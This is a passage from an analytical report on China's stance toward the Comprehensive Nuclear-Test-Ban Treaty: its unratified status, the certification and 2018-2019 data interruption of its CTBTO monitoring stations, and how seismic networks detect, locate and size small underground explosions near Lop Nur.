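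Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 is less informative. It gave China another reason to think that the treaty would not enter into force soon, and it made it politically easier for any state to loosen its commitments. China did not renounce its signature, and it continued to bring monitoring stations into the network. This is consistent with a government that either values the ban as long as others observe it or wants to keep its reputation until it has a good excuse to test.

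The public evidence on China's growing arsenal is too limited to settle whether the testing explanation is right. A government planning new kinds of warhead has more reason to want new test data, but a larger arsenal does not by itself mean that China needs to test, because it can produce many more warheads of types it has already tested. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) lists early warning, command and control, rapid response, survivability and missile penetration among the capabilities China is improving. Most of these need no new warheads, but penetrating missile defences might, if China wants to put more or lighter warheads on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper gives only a limited view of the reasons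 for the build-up.

President Trump's order of 30 October 2025 changed China's choice about ratification more than any event since the Senate vote. On his way to meet President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump wrote that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries' programmes. Three days later his energy secretary said that the planned tests were not nuclear explosions. Later official statements suggested that the United States would match whatever Russia and China were supposedly doing. According to the Hoover analysis, the yield might be up to about two kilograms of TNT equivalent if the standard is a barely supercritical experiment, but could be ten tons or more if it is the disputed Chinese event of 2020.

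The order made it more useful for China to remain free to respond. If the United States tested first, China could follow with much less political damage, and it would probably learn more from each test because it has much less data. But China could also have responded to the order by ratifying, which would have let it present itself as the defender of the ban and isolate Washington, with few legal consequences for itself. It chose only to criticise. In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, Shen urged the United States to reaffirm the moratorium, stop creating excuses for new tests and take concrete steps towards the treaty's entry into force.

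That choice counts against the idea that China stays out only because it would gain nothing by ratifying, because the diplomatic gain had rarely been larger. China probably values its freedom to test in response to an American test more than that gain, although it would have acted the same way if its bureaucracy had stopped thinking about ratification.

Waiting for the United States and keeping the option to test are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either would lead China not to ratify while the United States has not. They may also be parts of one policy, in which China keeps the option mainly so that it can test if the United States does. The table shows how China would probably act in two situations that have not yet arisen.

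| Main reason for not ratifying | If the United States ratified | If the United States set off a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the United States | China ratifies soon afterwards | China stays out and may test in reply |
| Keeping the option to test | China finds new reasons for delay | China tests, probably more than it needs to in order to match the United States |
| Fear of inspections | China hesitates more as entry into force comes closer | No clear prediction |
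| Little gain while others stay out | China waits for India and the other missing states | China stays out, with no clear prediction about testing |
| No champion in Beijing | Nothing happens until a senior leader intervenes | No clear prediction |

China's response to an American ratification would reveal more about why it has not ratified than its response to an American nuclear explosion, since China might answer an explosion with one of its own even if it had no technical need for new data.

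## How China's monitoring stations were certified and connected

China's moratorium only requires it not to test, but hosting monitoring stations takes work from several Chinese agencies every year, and outsiders can check some of the results. None of China's twelve monitoring facilities was connected to Vienna before 2013. Regular data transmission began in 2014, and six of the twelve still lack certification. In 2018 the certified stations stopped sending data for more than a year. The United States later accused China of blocking the data, while the CTBTO attributed the gap to negotiations over contracts.

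### How a station joins the network

CTBTO's annual report for 2020 describes most of the steps by which a station joins the network. *Technical training for Chinese station managers*, CTBTO's account of a September 2013 course in Vienna, explains the testing phase.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Site survey | Engineers check whether the place listed in the treaty suits the instruments | The host state, which gives access, together with the CTBTO |
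| Installation | Site preparation, construction and fitting of equipment, until the station is ready to send data | The host state and the CTBTO |
| Testing and evaluation | The station sends data to Vienna under a contract, and the CTBTO judges its performance | The host state and the operator, who must agree to send |
| Certification | The CTBTO finds that the station meets all technical specifications | The CTBTO |
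| Post-certification contract | The CTBTO pays the operator a fixed sum to run and maintain the station | The CTBTO and the operator |
| Routine transmission | The station sends data for as long as it operates | The operator and the host state |

The CTBTO alone decides whether to certify a station. But it can only judge the data it receives, so a host country can delay certification indefinitely by sending none.

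The technical standards allow few interruptions. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mainly by the organisation's staff, lists the minimum requirements. A primary seismic station must send data continuously, with a delay of less than five minutes, and at least 98 per cent of its data must be available, so it can lose about seven days of data a year. In an array of nine sensors, at least eight must be working. Auxiliary seismic stations must meet the same 98 per cent standard but send data only on request from the IDC, the data centre in Vienna. The station or its national data centre must also store more than seven days of readings, so short gaps can be filled later.

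Not every certified station has a post-certification contract. In 2020 the CTBTO spent about $19 million on such contracts for 183 facilities, or roughly $104,000 each. In return, the operators carry out preventive maintenance and report monthly on their performance. Under the treaty, the host country must pay the regular running costs of auxiliary seismic stations, including security.

### The route through Beijing

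China's two primary seismic stations, at Hailar in the north-east and Lanzhou in the centre, are arrays of nine sensors each. Combining the nine recordings strengthens a real signal and cancels part of the random noise. Under ideal conditions, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so nine sensors triple it.

Each array collects its readings at a central recording facility. The readings then pass through a separate subnetwork at China's national data centre in Beijing to the IDC, according to CTBTO's *2017* (2017), an announcement of that year's certifications. The national data centre also receives data and findings from the IDC because it advises the Chinese government on compliance with the treaty.

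With this route, Beijing could stop the data from both arrays at a single point, without involving the staff at either station. Falsifying the data would be harder. Certified stations must authenticate what they send, so Vienna can check whether anyone has altered the readings on the way. Seismic stations also report whether someone has opened the vault or borehole holding the instruments.

The stations belong to several parts of the Chinese state. Disease control authorities run the radionuclide stations in Beijing and Lanzhou, and a provincial environmental centre runs the one in Guangzhou. The Institute of Geophysics of the national earthquake service helped to set up the two seismic arrays. The armed forces are also involved. When Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's executive secretary, came to China for the first certification in 2016, he thanked a general from the equipment department of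 the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) reports the general's reply that the certification showed "China's positive attitude toward the CTBT". No agency could finish the work alone, and any of them could probably slow it down.

### The twelve facilities in August 2026

The table combines the status that CTBTO listed for each facility in August 2026 with the dates in its earlier announcements.

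| Facility | Treaty code | What has happened | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou, radionuclide | RN21 | Working by 2011, certification ceremony on 16 December 2016 | Certified |
| Guangzhou, radionuclide | RN22 | Certified on 13 September 2017 | Certified |
| Hailar, primary seismic | PS12 | Certified on 27 November 2017, renewal under way in 2025 | Certified |
| Lanzhou, primary seismic | PS13 | Certified on 27 November 2017, renewal under way in 2025 | Certified |
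| Beijing, radionuclide | RN20 | Certified on 8 December 2017 | Certified |
| Kunming, infrasound | IS16 | Certified in 2025, certificate presented in October | Certified |
| Sheshan (Shanghai), auxiliary seismic | AS22 | Complete by January 2014, certification launched in October 2025 | Installed |
| Xi'an, auxiliary seismic | AS23 | Complete by January 2014, certification launched in October 2025 | Installed |
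| Baijiatuan, auxiliary seismic | AS20 | Complete by January 2014 | Installed |
| Kunming, auxiliary seismic | AS21 | Complete by January 2014, visited by the CTBTO's head in 2023 | Installed |
| Beijing, infrasound | IS15 | Not yet complete | Under construction |
| Beijing, radionuclide laboratory | RL6 | Hosted by the national data centre | Planned |

The laboratory may be further along than "planned". In November 2023 CTBTO wrote that the national data centre already hosted the laboratory, but that the laboratory still needed certification.

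China is far behind the network as a whole in certification. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations and 14 certified laboratories at the end of 2025. That is 307 of 337 planned facilities, or 91 per cent, and the total was the same in July 2026. Six of China's twelve facilities are certified, compared with 301 of 325 (93 per cent) in the rest of the world. China hosts less than 4 per cent of the planned facilities but a fifth of the 30 that still lack certification.

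Construction explains only a small part of the difference. At the end of 2025, eight stations in the whole network were installed but uncertified. Four of them were China's auxiliary seismic stations, which the CTBTO had described as complete in January 2014. Many developing countries struggle to maintain such stations because they have no national network to support them. China has a national earthquake service with its own network centre, so this is very unlikely to be its problem. The CTBTO has not publicly explained why these four stations have gone more than twelve years without certification. They may need new equipment or secure links to be certified, but China could have supplied these long ago if it had made them a priority.

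In 2021 China was well behind most signatories, but ahead of the states that had built no stations. Hiroshima for Peace, a project in the Japanese city, named Egypt and Iran as signatories where the work was lagging that year, along with the non-signatories India, North Korea, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It described nearly half of China's stations as uncertified, though seven of its twelve facilities were uncertified at the time.

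### Why no data came before 2014

On 1 January 2014, the CTBTO started to receive data from key stations in China. CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014) announced this five days later and mentioned that none of the stations had been connected to the International Data Centre (IDC) before 2013. It gave no reason for the earlier lack of data.

By September 2013 ten of China's eleven stations were already producing data, so unfinished or broken equipment cannot be the main reason. The radionuclide station in Lanzhou had detected radioactivity from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and its operator said the readings had helped inform the local population. The CTBTO in Vienna received no data from the station at the time, although CTBTO stations elsewhere were tracking the same fallout.

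The remaining explanations are legal or political. One is that China had not concluded the contracts for testing and evaluation. Much of the 2013 training course for Chinese station managers covered how to conclude them. But other hosts had signed such contracts years earlier, and this explanation leaves open why China had not.

China may also have shared the doubts of some CTBTO members about whether host countries must provide any routine data before the treaty enters into force. This would explain the lack of data, but not why it ended in 2014, when the treaty was no closer to entering into force.

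A third possibility is that the military worried about what the data would reveal. Readings from inside China help other countries detect small explosions there and study China's earthquakes and mines. The military's part in the later certifications makes this explanation plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and the stations are all far from the test site at Lop Nur.

China seems mainly to have needed to make a decision before its stations could send data. Zerbo took office in August 2013 and travelled to China within days, where the two sides agreed to go ahead with sending data. Operators came to Vienna for two days of training in September, and data arrived on 1 January 2014. In welcoming the change, Zerbo urged "other countries with unresolved issues regarding our stations" to follow China's example, so there had evidently been an issue to resolve as well as technical work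 to finish. Five months is a short time for settling a serious objection, which suggests that the matter may instead have lacked a senior official to push it. The lack of such an official is also one possible reason China has not ratified the treaty.

### From first data to six certificates

The first Chinese station gained certification almost three years after data transmission began. The ceremony for the Lanzhou radionuclide station took place in December 2016, three months after China voted for the Security Council's resolution on the treaty and joined the P5 statement. Vice Foreign Minister Liu Zhenmin told Zerbo that the first certification would help complete the others.

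The CTBTO certified four more Chinese stations between September and December 2017. It welcomed the new seismic coverage and the extra radionuclide stations in a region where its network had important gaps. China then went almost eight years without another certification.

Certification had also slowed in the rest of the world. The total number of certified facilities rose only from 302 at the end of 2020 to 307 at the end of 2025, because most of the easy cases were finished. But most of China's uncertified stations were complete, while many of those elsewhere have not been started.

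The infrasound station at Kunming was certified more than a decade after it was installed, whichever of two conflicting installation dates is right. A 2013 photograph has a caption about celebrating the installation, but in January 2014 the CTBTO said it still expected the installation later that year.

Progress resumed after Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, visited China in November 2023 and pressed for certification of the remaining facilities. Floyd returned in October 2025. According to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025), which quotes the foreign ministry, he met officials from the foreign and defence ministries, the earthquake administration and local governments. He also handed over the certificate for Kunming. At the same time, he and the head of the arms control department attended a ceremony launching certification for the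 auxiliary seismic stations in Shanghai and Xi'an, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry Sun* (2025). Ten months later, neither station had received its certificate.

The main steps in 2013, 2016 and 2025 all coincided with visits by the CTBTO's executive secretary. The 2013 visit came before the training and the data, so it helped cause the progress that time. In 2016 and 2025, the two sides may have saved completed work for a ceremony. China also seems to complete technical steps when they bring some diplomatic credit, as in 2025, when the treaty was entering its thirtieth anniversary year.

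Certification is an imperfect guide to how much data Vienna receives. In December 2016, when only the Lanzhou radionuclide station had been certified, five other Chinese stations were regularly sending data. At most four of those five were certified in 2017, so at least one was sending data long before it was certified, if it ever was. In mid-2018, five stations were certified but none of them was sending data.

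### The missing facility agreement

The CTBTO and China have still not concluded a facility agreement, which governs the organisation's site surveys, upgrades, maintenance and certification at stations in a host country. Such agreements also grant the CTBTO the legal privileges of an international organisation, including exemption from taxes and customs duties, which matters because stations regularly need equipment from abroad.

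China was one of 39 host states, out of 89, that had not signed a facility agreement or a similar arrangement by the end of 2025, although few of the others host as many facilities. The other 50 had signed, and 42 of these arrangements were in force. The number of states that have signed has grown slowly, from 49 in 2020, and the only agreement to enter into force in 2025 was with Indonesia.

The CTBTO's report for 2020 says that in some countries, which it does not name, the lack of an agreement leads to high costs and long delays in maintaining certified stations, and so reduces the amount of data that reaches Vienna. China would be exposed to this problem now, because the CTBTO is renewing both of China's primary seismic stations and has had to buy equipment urgently for a third station.

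However, the missing agreement does not explain why half of China's facilities lack certification. Six stations were certified without one, and the CTBTO made separate contracts for testing and running them. It is also unclear why China has not signed. A host may have to change its national rules to put the CTBTO's immunities into effect, and Chinese officials may see little reason to do this for a treaty that is not in force. Signing would require little of China, and Indonesia's example shows that negotiations can succeed after a long delay. The agreement is useful for outside observers to watch because it would turn China's case-by-case cooperation into a standing legal commitment without waiting for ratification.

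### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

In April 2020 the US State Department published its annual report on other countries' compliance with their arms control commitments. The department accused China of frequently "blocking the flow of data from the monitoring stations" (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). It cited the missing data, together with activity at the test site, as reasons for concern that China might not be observing the zero-yield standard.

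A CTBTO spokeswoman gave a different account in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. She confirmed that data from all certified Chinese stations had stopped in 2018, after testing and certification were complete, but said the reason was a negotiation. The CTBTO and the station operators finished negotiating their post-certification contracts in August 2019, and all five stations started sending data again.

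The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both say the flow of data resumed in August 2019, and the State Department said the gap lasted more than a year. They disagree about whether the gap was a normal result of the contract talks or a choice by the Chinese government.

Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, sided with the CTBTO and called the interruptions a normal part of certifying stations. The dates make this doubtful, because the Lanzhou radionuclide station was certified by December 2016 and the spokeswoman placed the interruption in 2018. The station seems to have kept sending data for at least a year after certification without a post-certification contract. The testing contracts may have stayed in force until all five stations had passed, but even if they did, certification did not automatically cut off the data.

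Many stations in other countries also operate without such a contract. At the end of 2020 the CTBTO had certified 288 stations, and its contracts covered 167 stations and noble gas systems, so at least 121 certified stations had no contract. Most of these were probably auxiliary seismic stations, which run at the host's expense and send data only on request. But 180 of the certified stations were of other kinds, so at least 13 of those had no contract either.

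These numbers show that a certified station can operate without a contract, but they do not prove that each station was sending data. There seems to be no public record of how many other countries stopped sending data while waiting for an expected contract, or for how long, so nobody can say whether a gap of more than a year was normal.

The timing of the interruption points to a central decision. Data from all five stations stopped in the same year and resumed in the same month, even though at least four organisations, in different cities and under different authorities, ran or helped to run them. If the stations had each been waiting for their own contract, they would probably have stopped and restarted at different times. Either Beijing told the operators to stop sending data or the national data centre stopped forwarding it, though a joint negotiation covering all five stations would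 have produced much the same pattern.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. At the average cost for 2020, contracts for five stations would have cost about $520,000 a year, which China could easily have paid itself while the talks continued. It might still have refused on principle, because the CTBTO was supposed to pay, or to avoid setting a precedent of sending data without a contract. In either case, China used the data as leverage or at least did not mind withholding them.

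The CTBTO's account is therefore probably right about what caused the interruption, and the American account is partly right that China chose to let it happen. The State Department's word "frequently" is harder to defend, because the CTBTO described one long interruption after certification. The department may have been counting shorter breaks, or the years before 2014, but it did not publish a list. It also dated the certifications to 2018, although the CTBTO had completed them by December 2017. It may have been thinking of a later ceremony in Guangzhou for the four newer stations, which CGTN's *Total Ban on Nuclear Weapons Tests* covered on Chinese state television.

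Neither the CTBTO nor the Trump administration was neutral. The CTBTO depends on the goodwill of the countries that host its stations, so it had reason to describe a dispute with China as routine. The administration was trying to draw China into nuclear arms talks, and some former arms control officials thought it was more interested in scoring points than in resolving the dispute.

### Did the missing data point to a hidden test?

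The State Department itself said only that it could not rule out forbidden activity at the test site, and in the same 2020 report it acknowledged other, more plausible explanations for the missing data. In its earlier public report, covering 2018, the department said China had probably carried out several tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons. It did not mention missing data in that report, even though the stations had stopped sending data during that year.

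On 16 April 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied by restating China's support for the treaty and for its own moratorium, and praising China's contribution to the CTBTO's work. The remarks that Kimball quotes do not address the interruption.

The next report, which the Biden administration published in April 2021, dropped the charge of interference with data. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) compared it with the 2020 report. The new report also left out the large excavations and the use of chambers to contain explosions, but it still mentioned possible preparations to use Lop Nur year-round and a lack of transparency about testing.

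This was not necessarily a retraction. The 2021 report covered 2020, and the data had been flowing again since the summer of 2019, so there was no new interruption to report. But the new administration also stopped mentioning the containment chambers and excavations, though nothing suggests that China had removed the chambers or filled in the tunnels. More likely, the administration was cautious about evidence it considered weak or ambiguous, including the missing data.

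The interruption would also have been a poor way to hide a large test. None of China's twelve facilities is in Xinjiang, where the Lop Nur test site lies. The two nearest stations, at Lanzhou, are roughly 1,400 kilometres from the site, and the array at Hailar is about 2,500 kilometres away. Stations in other countries, which China could not switch off, kept recording throughout. One of them, Makanchi in Kazakhstan, is closer to Lop Nur than any Chinese station.

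The loss was more serious for very small explosions, because their weak signals may reach only a few stations. The arrays at Lanzhou and Hailar would have recorded such an explosion from the east, which helps analysts locate it when most other nearby readings come from the west and north. Lanzhou's radionuclide station is also well placed to catch particles from Lop Nur, because winds at that latitude usually blow from the west. The CTBTO said in 2014 that China's data significantly improved the network's coverage. There appears to be no public estimate of how much the network's coverage of Lop Nur weakened when those data stopped.

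It is also uncertain whether analysts ever recovered the missing readings. The technical standards require storage for only a little more than seven days of data. China may have kept its own recordings for longer, but the CTBTO did not mention in its published remarks whether China handed them over. If it did, analysts could still have found an event by searching the data later. Otherwise, the IDC has lost more than a year of readings from all five stations.

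### Data since August 2019

The public evidence since then is more favourable to China, but there is little of it. In April 2020 the CTBTO's spokeswoman said that there had been "virtually no interruption" in Chinese data since September 2019. Her statement covers about seven months and ends two months before the disputed event of 22 June 2020. The CTBTO sends signatories a weekly summary of data availability, so governments can check how reliable each host has been. It does not appear to publish percentages for the individual Chinese stations, so outsiders do not know whether they have met the 98 per cent standard.

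Later documents contain no further complaint about China withholding data, but they show that the equipment is wearing out. In 2025 CTBTO staff or contractors visited the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou for maintenance or recovery. The CTBTO also made an urgent purchase for Guangzhou because the station was unable to carry out its task or at risk of becoming so. Seventeen other urgent purchases went to stations in countries such as Canada, Japan and New Zealand, so nothing here suggests a problem peculiar to China.

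The arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou were among the dozens of facilities that the CTBTO was rebuilding or re-equipping that year. Such work can itself cause gaps in the data. Once the upgrades are complete, the CTBTO will have to review both stations again to confirm that they still meet certification standards.

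## How small underground explosions are detected

Every known nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground. An explosion in the air or under water spreads too much radioactive debris and sound for any government to expect to hide it, but a small one in deep rock may cause only a faint tremor. Monitoring the test ban therefore depends mainly on seismometers, and on whether analysts can tell a faint explosion from daily earthquakes and mining blasts.

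### From the explosion to the bulletin

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, and the push travels away as a P wave, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. S waves, in which the ground moves from side to side, travel at about 60 per cent of the P wave's speed, so they arrive later. Surface waves spread along the top of the crust.

The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), which Liang draws on, explains how distance affects the signal. P waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the source, so stations outside China can monitor the whole country. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres can record much smaller events, but uneven rock in the crust and upper mantle distorts the waves that reach them.

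The IDC in Vienna processes readings from primary seismic stations in ten-minute blocks, as Coyne and colleagues describe. Software first discards faulty channels and filters out the noisiest frequencies. A wave reaches each sensor in an array at a slightly different time, so the software shifts the recordings to line up waves from one direction, then adds them together. This strengthens any signal from that direction.

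Next, the software looks for a sudden rise in signal strength by comparing a short-term average (STA), taken over about one second, with a long-term average (LTA), taken over about 60 seconds:

signal-to-noise ratio = STA / LTA

When the ratio passes a threshold, typically between 3.5 and 6 at a station without an array, the software records a possible detection. In one example from GERES, an array in Germany, three combinations of direction and frequency gave ratios of 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0 for the same signal. The first two passed their thresholds, and the software kept the stronger. This detector can find a signal of any shape, but it misses signals that barely rise above the noise.

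For each detection, the software measures the time, strength, direction and apparent speed of the wave. At an array, an apparent speed of 11 kilometres a second or more indicates a P wave from a distant event, while 2.9 to 5.7 kilometres a second indicates an S wave from a closer one. Another program then looks for one place and time of origin that would explain the arrivals at several stations. It starts from a rough guess, predicts when the waves should have arrived, and corrects the guess until the next correction would be smaller than half a kilometre and half a second. The IDC issues automatic lists of the results about one, three and six hours after the event.

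Analysts correct the last of these lists and add events that the software missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which the IDC aims to publish within ten days, or within two days once the treaty is in force. About 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin began as automatic entries, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026).

An event needs at least 4.6 points to enter the bulletin, and in practice at least three primary stations must record it. The first P wave adds up to 1.8 points at a primary array (1.0 for its arrival time and 0.4 each for its direction and speed) and up to 1.4 at a primary station without an array. Clear P waves at three arrays give 5.4 points, which is enough. At three stations without arrays they give only 4.2, which is too few unless the stations also record later waves.

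This rule makes China's arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou more important than its four uncertified auxiliary stations. Auxiliary stations help locate an event more precisely, but their detections add no points, so they cannot help a weak event qualify for the bulletin.

### Detection, location and identification

One good station can detect that the ground moved, but locating the event normally takes three or more. A single array can estimate the event's direction and distance, though small errors in either can shift the estimated location by many kilometres.

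More stations and stronger signals reduce the error in locating an event. For North Korea's nuclear tests, the area of uncertainty shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100 as the network grew, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). The later tests were also mostly larger, so the added stations explain only part of the improvement. An event more than ten kilometres down is very unlikely to be an explosion, but analysts often cannot measure the depth of a small event accurately.

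To identify an event as an explosion, analysts have to compare different kinds of waves, and the weaker ones may be lost in the noise. They also have far more events to rule out at low magnitudes. The National Research Council counts about 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4 worldwide, and about ten times as many for each magnitude lower. The signals also become ten times weaker with each drop of one magnitude.

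The exception to this order is when one or two stations are close enough to record clear P and S waves. Analysts may then be able to recognise an explosion even if too few stations recorded it to locate it properly. They would have good evidence of what happened but only a rough idea of where, which is awkward near a test site that also has earthquakes.

Even after a small event has been confidently identified as an explosion, proving that it was nuclear would probably require radioactive debris or an on-site inspection, according to the National Research Council.

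### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists usually express the size of a possible test as its body-wave magnitude, mb, which they calculate from the strength of the P wave after correcting for distance and depth. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means ground motion ten times as strong. For explosions at Lop Nur in hard rock or below the water table, the National Research Council gives this formula, with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

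mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*)

For an explosion of 500 tons, *Y* is 0.5 and its logarithm is about −0.30. Multiplying by 0.75 gives −0.23, so the magnitude is about 4.2.

Kitov plotted more than 5,000 events that the IDC had found in a wide region around Lop Nur between 2003 and 2025. Small earthquakes normally outnumber larger ones in a regular proportion, but below about magnitude 4.0 the IDC's bulletin contained fewer events than this pattern predicts. The bulletin is therefore roughly complete down to magnitude 4.0 and misses a growing share of events below that. Reversing the earlier calculation, with mb set to 4.0, gives a logarithm of −0.6 for the yield, or about 0.25 kilotons (250 tons).

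These yields assume that the explosive was in close contact with the rock, and they depend on how well the rock carries P waves. Nevada's rock carries them less well, so the constant there is 4.05 instead of 4.45, and a magnitude of 4.0 would mean about 860 tons.

The factor of 0.75 is doubtful for small explosions because it comes mostly from tests above one kiloton, which testers buried deeper as the yield increased. A government would probably not bury a very small test as close to the surface as that pattern implies, so the National Research Council uses a factor of 1.0 below magnitude 4. With that factor, an event just under magnitude 4.0 at Lop Nur would have a yield of about 350 tons. The two factors' estimates differ proportionally more for smaller events. At magnitude 3, a factor of 0.75 gives 12 tons and a factor of 1.0 gives 35 tons.

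Other researchers have fitted slightly different constants. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference paper on the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, proposes mb = 4.55 + log₁₀(*Y*). If the same relation held at Lop Nur, a magnitude of 4.0 would correspond to a yield of about 280 tons.

Magnitude estimates are also less certain for small events. Fewer stations record them, so each reading has more influence on the average, as the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains. An error of 0.3 magnitude units changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2 to 2.5, depending on the formula. For a very small event, seismic data can therefore give only a range of possible yields, even without any attempt to hide the explosion.

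### Searching with the signals of past events

Analysts can find weaker events if they already know what signal to look for. Waves from two events at nearly the same place follow nearly the same path to a station, so the recordings look alike even if one event was much smaller. In waveform cross-correlation, software slides the recording of a known event, called a template, along new data and calculates at each moment how well the two match:

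C = Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / √(Σ*xᵢ*² × Σ*yᵢ*²)

Here *x* is the template and *y* is an equally long stretch of new data. *C* is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape, whatever their size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Because the method compares shapes, it can find signals too weak for the ordinary detector. In artificial random noise, it can recover a signal with about a tenth of the noise's amplitude.

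*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) examines six small aftershocks of North Korea's last two nuclear tests. The IDC's routine processing had found two of them. Templates from the nuclear explosions revealed three more, and a template from another aftershock revealed the sixth. IDC analysts confirmed the three found with the explosion templates but did not add them to the bulletin, because only two primary stations had recorded each one.

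Aftershocks also matched each other better than they matched explosions. For one aftershock, recorded at an array in South Korea, an aftershock template gave a correlation of 0.087, against 0.046 for an explosion template. Both correlations are far below 1, but the software could still detect them because they were well above the correlation with ordinary noise.

Kitov estimates that cross-correlation can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. In earlier trials, IDC analysts using it found 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the bulletin's rules. A tenfold improvement around Lop Nur would lower the threshold from about magnitude 4 to about 3, or from roughly 350 tons to 35 with the factor of 1.0.

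Lop Nur suits this method fairly well because China's past tests there supply templates. But at regional distances a template works only for events within several kilometres of the original, and the area's many natural earthquakes produce background signals that can hide a match. A match also shows only that two events produced similar waves in similar places. Kitov, who has used the method to search data from June 2020, notes that analysts still have to review what the software finds.

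### Why 500 tons and a few tons can both be right

On 6 February, CTBTO (2026) said that its network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) gave the same figure for "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions", which is harder than detecting them. According to CTBTO, its head, Robert Floyd, told the Conference on Disarmament that the system also registers extremely small events. In April, Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted him as saying he was "way less confident" below 500 tons.

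Other experts give much lower detection limits for known test sites. Liang quotes a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. They write that the monitoring system may detect new explosions of a few tons or less by using templates from past tests.

The National Research Council's estimates help reconcile these claims. The Council defines a detection threshold as the smallest magnitude at which there is a 90 per cent chance that enough stations will record an event to locate it. With the 38 primary stations that were sending data in late 2007, the threshold was magnitude 3.8 or lower everywhere in the world and 3.4 or lower in Asia, Europe and North Africa. The United States could lower the threshold to about 2.8 by using other stations closer to places of interest. Monitoring at a test site, for example under a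 transparency agreement, could lower it to about 2.2.

The table converts these magnitudes into yields for rock like that at Lop Nur, using both versions of the formula. All figures assume that nobody tried to muffle the explosion.

| Magnitude | What it describes | Yield with factor 0.75 | Yield with factor 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | IDC bulletin roughly complete around Lop Nur | 250 tons | 350 tons |
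| 3.8 | Primary network, whole world, 2007 | 140 tons | 220 tons |
| 3.4 | Primary network, Asia, Europe and North Africa, 2007 | 40 tons | 90 tons |
| 2.8 | Stations close to places of interest | 6 tons | 22 tons |
| 2.2 | Monitoring at a test site | 1 ton | 6 tons |

In regions where rock carries waves poorly, the worldwide threshold of 3.8 corresponds to about 560 tons. This is close to the CTBTO's figure, so that figure is probably a cautious promise meant to hold worldwide, including in places with such rock and few stations. Lop Nur is easier to monitor because its rock carries waves well and neighbouring Kazakhstan has sensitive arrays.

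Kitov estimates that the IDC bulletin is complete only to about magnitude 4.0 around Lop Nur, while the National Research Council gives a threshold of 3.4 for Asia. The Council's figure estimates what the stations can record, whereas Kitov's reflects what the IDC published, including in years when the network had fewer stations. Kitov's estimate is also rough and covers a large region, so the limit near the test site may be lower.

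The claim that explosions of a few tons can be detected applies to a familiar site under good conditions. Even then, three primary stations may not record the event, and analysts may not locate it well or recognise it as an explosion. A few tons may be a fair estimate of the smallest explosion a government could detect at Lop Nur, but 500 tons is a safer figure if it needs evidence that would persuade other governments.

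### Telling explosions from earthquakes

On 27 February 2022, a seismic event of magnitude 4.8 occurred about 25 kilometres from the tunnels at Lop Nur. An ordinary underground explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of about three kilotons. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event was natural.

An explosion mainly pushes rock outwards, which makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes strong S waves. Seismologists therefore divide the strength of the P wave by that of the S wave in the same range of frequencies. A high P/S ratio suggests an explosion and a low one suggests an earthquake. The rock along the way also changes both waves, so it is best to compare the ratio with those of known explosions and earthquakes from the same area.

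Gibbons and colleagues compared the 2022 recordings from central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and Chinese nuclear tests at Lop Nur, and found that they looked more like the earthquakes. They also had evidence that did not depend on this comparison. The source was 20 to 25 kilometres deep, far below any plausible explosion, and waves recorded in Alaska supported that depth. Its motion fitted slip on a fault, with almost no change in volume, whereas an explosion would have pushed outwards in every direction.

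An earthquake sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others, so a closer station does not always get a better recording. Stations in central Asia and Alaska recorded the event best, while those in China, Europe and Australia had weaker signals relative to the noise.

For larger events, the IDC's most effective test compares body waves with surface waves, because an earthquake makes stronger surface waves than an explosion of the same body-wave magnitude. Small events often make surface waves too weak to measure, but the P/S ratio still works at regional distances for many of these events.

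Kitov and Rozhkov tested the ratio on North Korea's six nuclear explosions and the six aftershocks. At each of the four stations they used, the ratio separated explosions from aftershocks more clearly at higher frequencies. Using data from one South Korean array alone, they calculated a probability of less than 0.004 per cent that any of the aftershocks belonged to the same group as the explosions.

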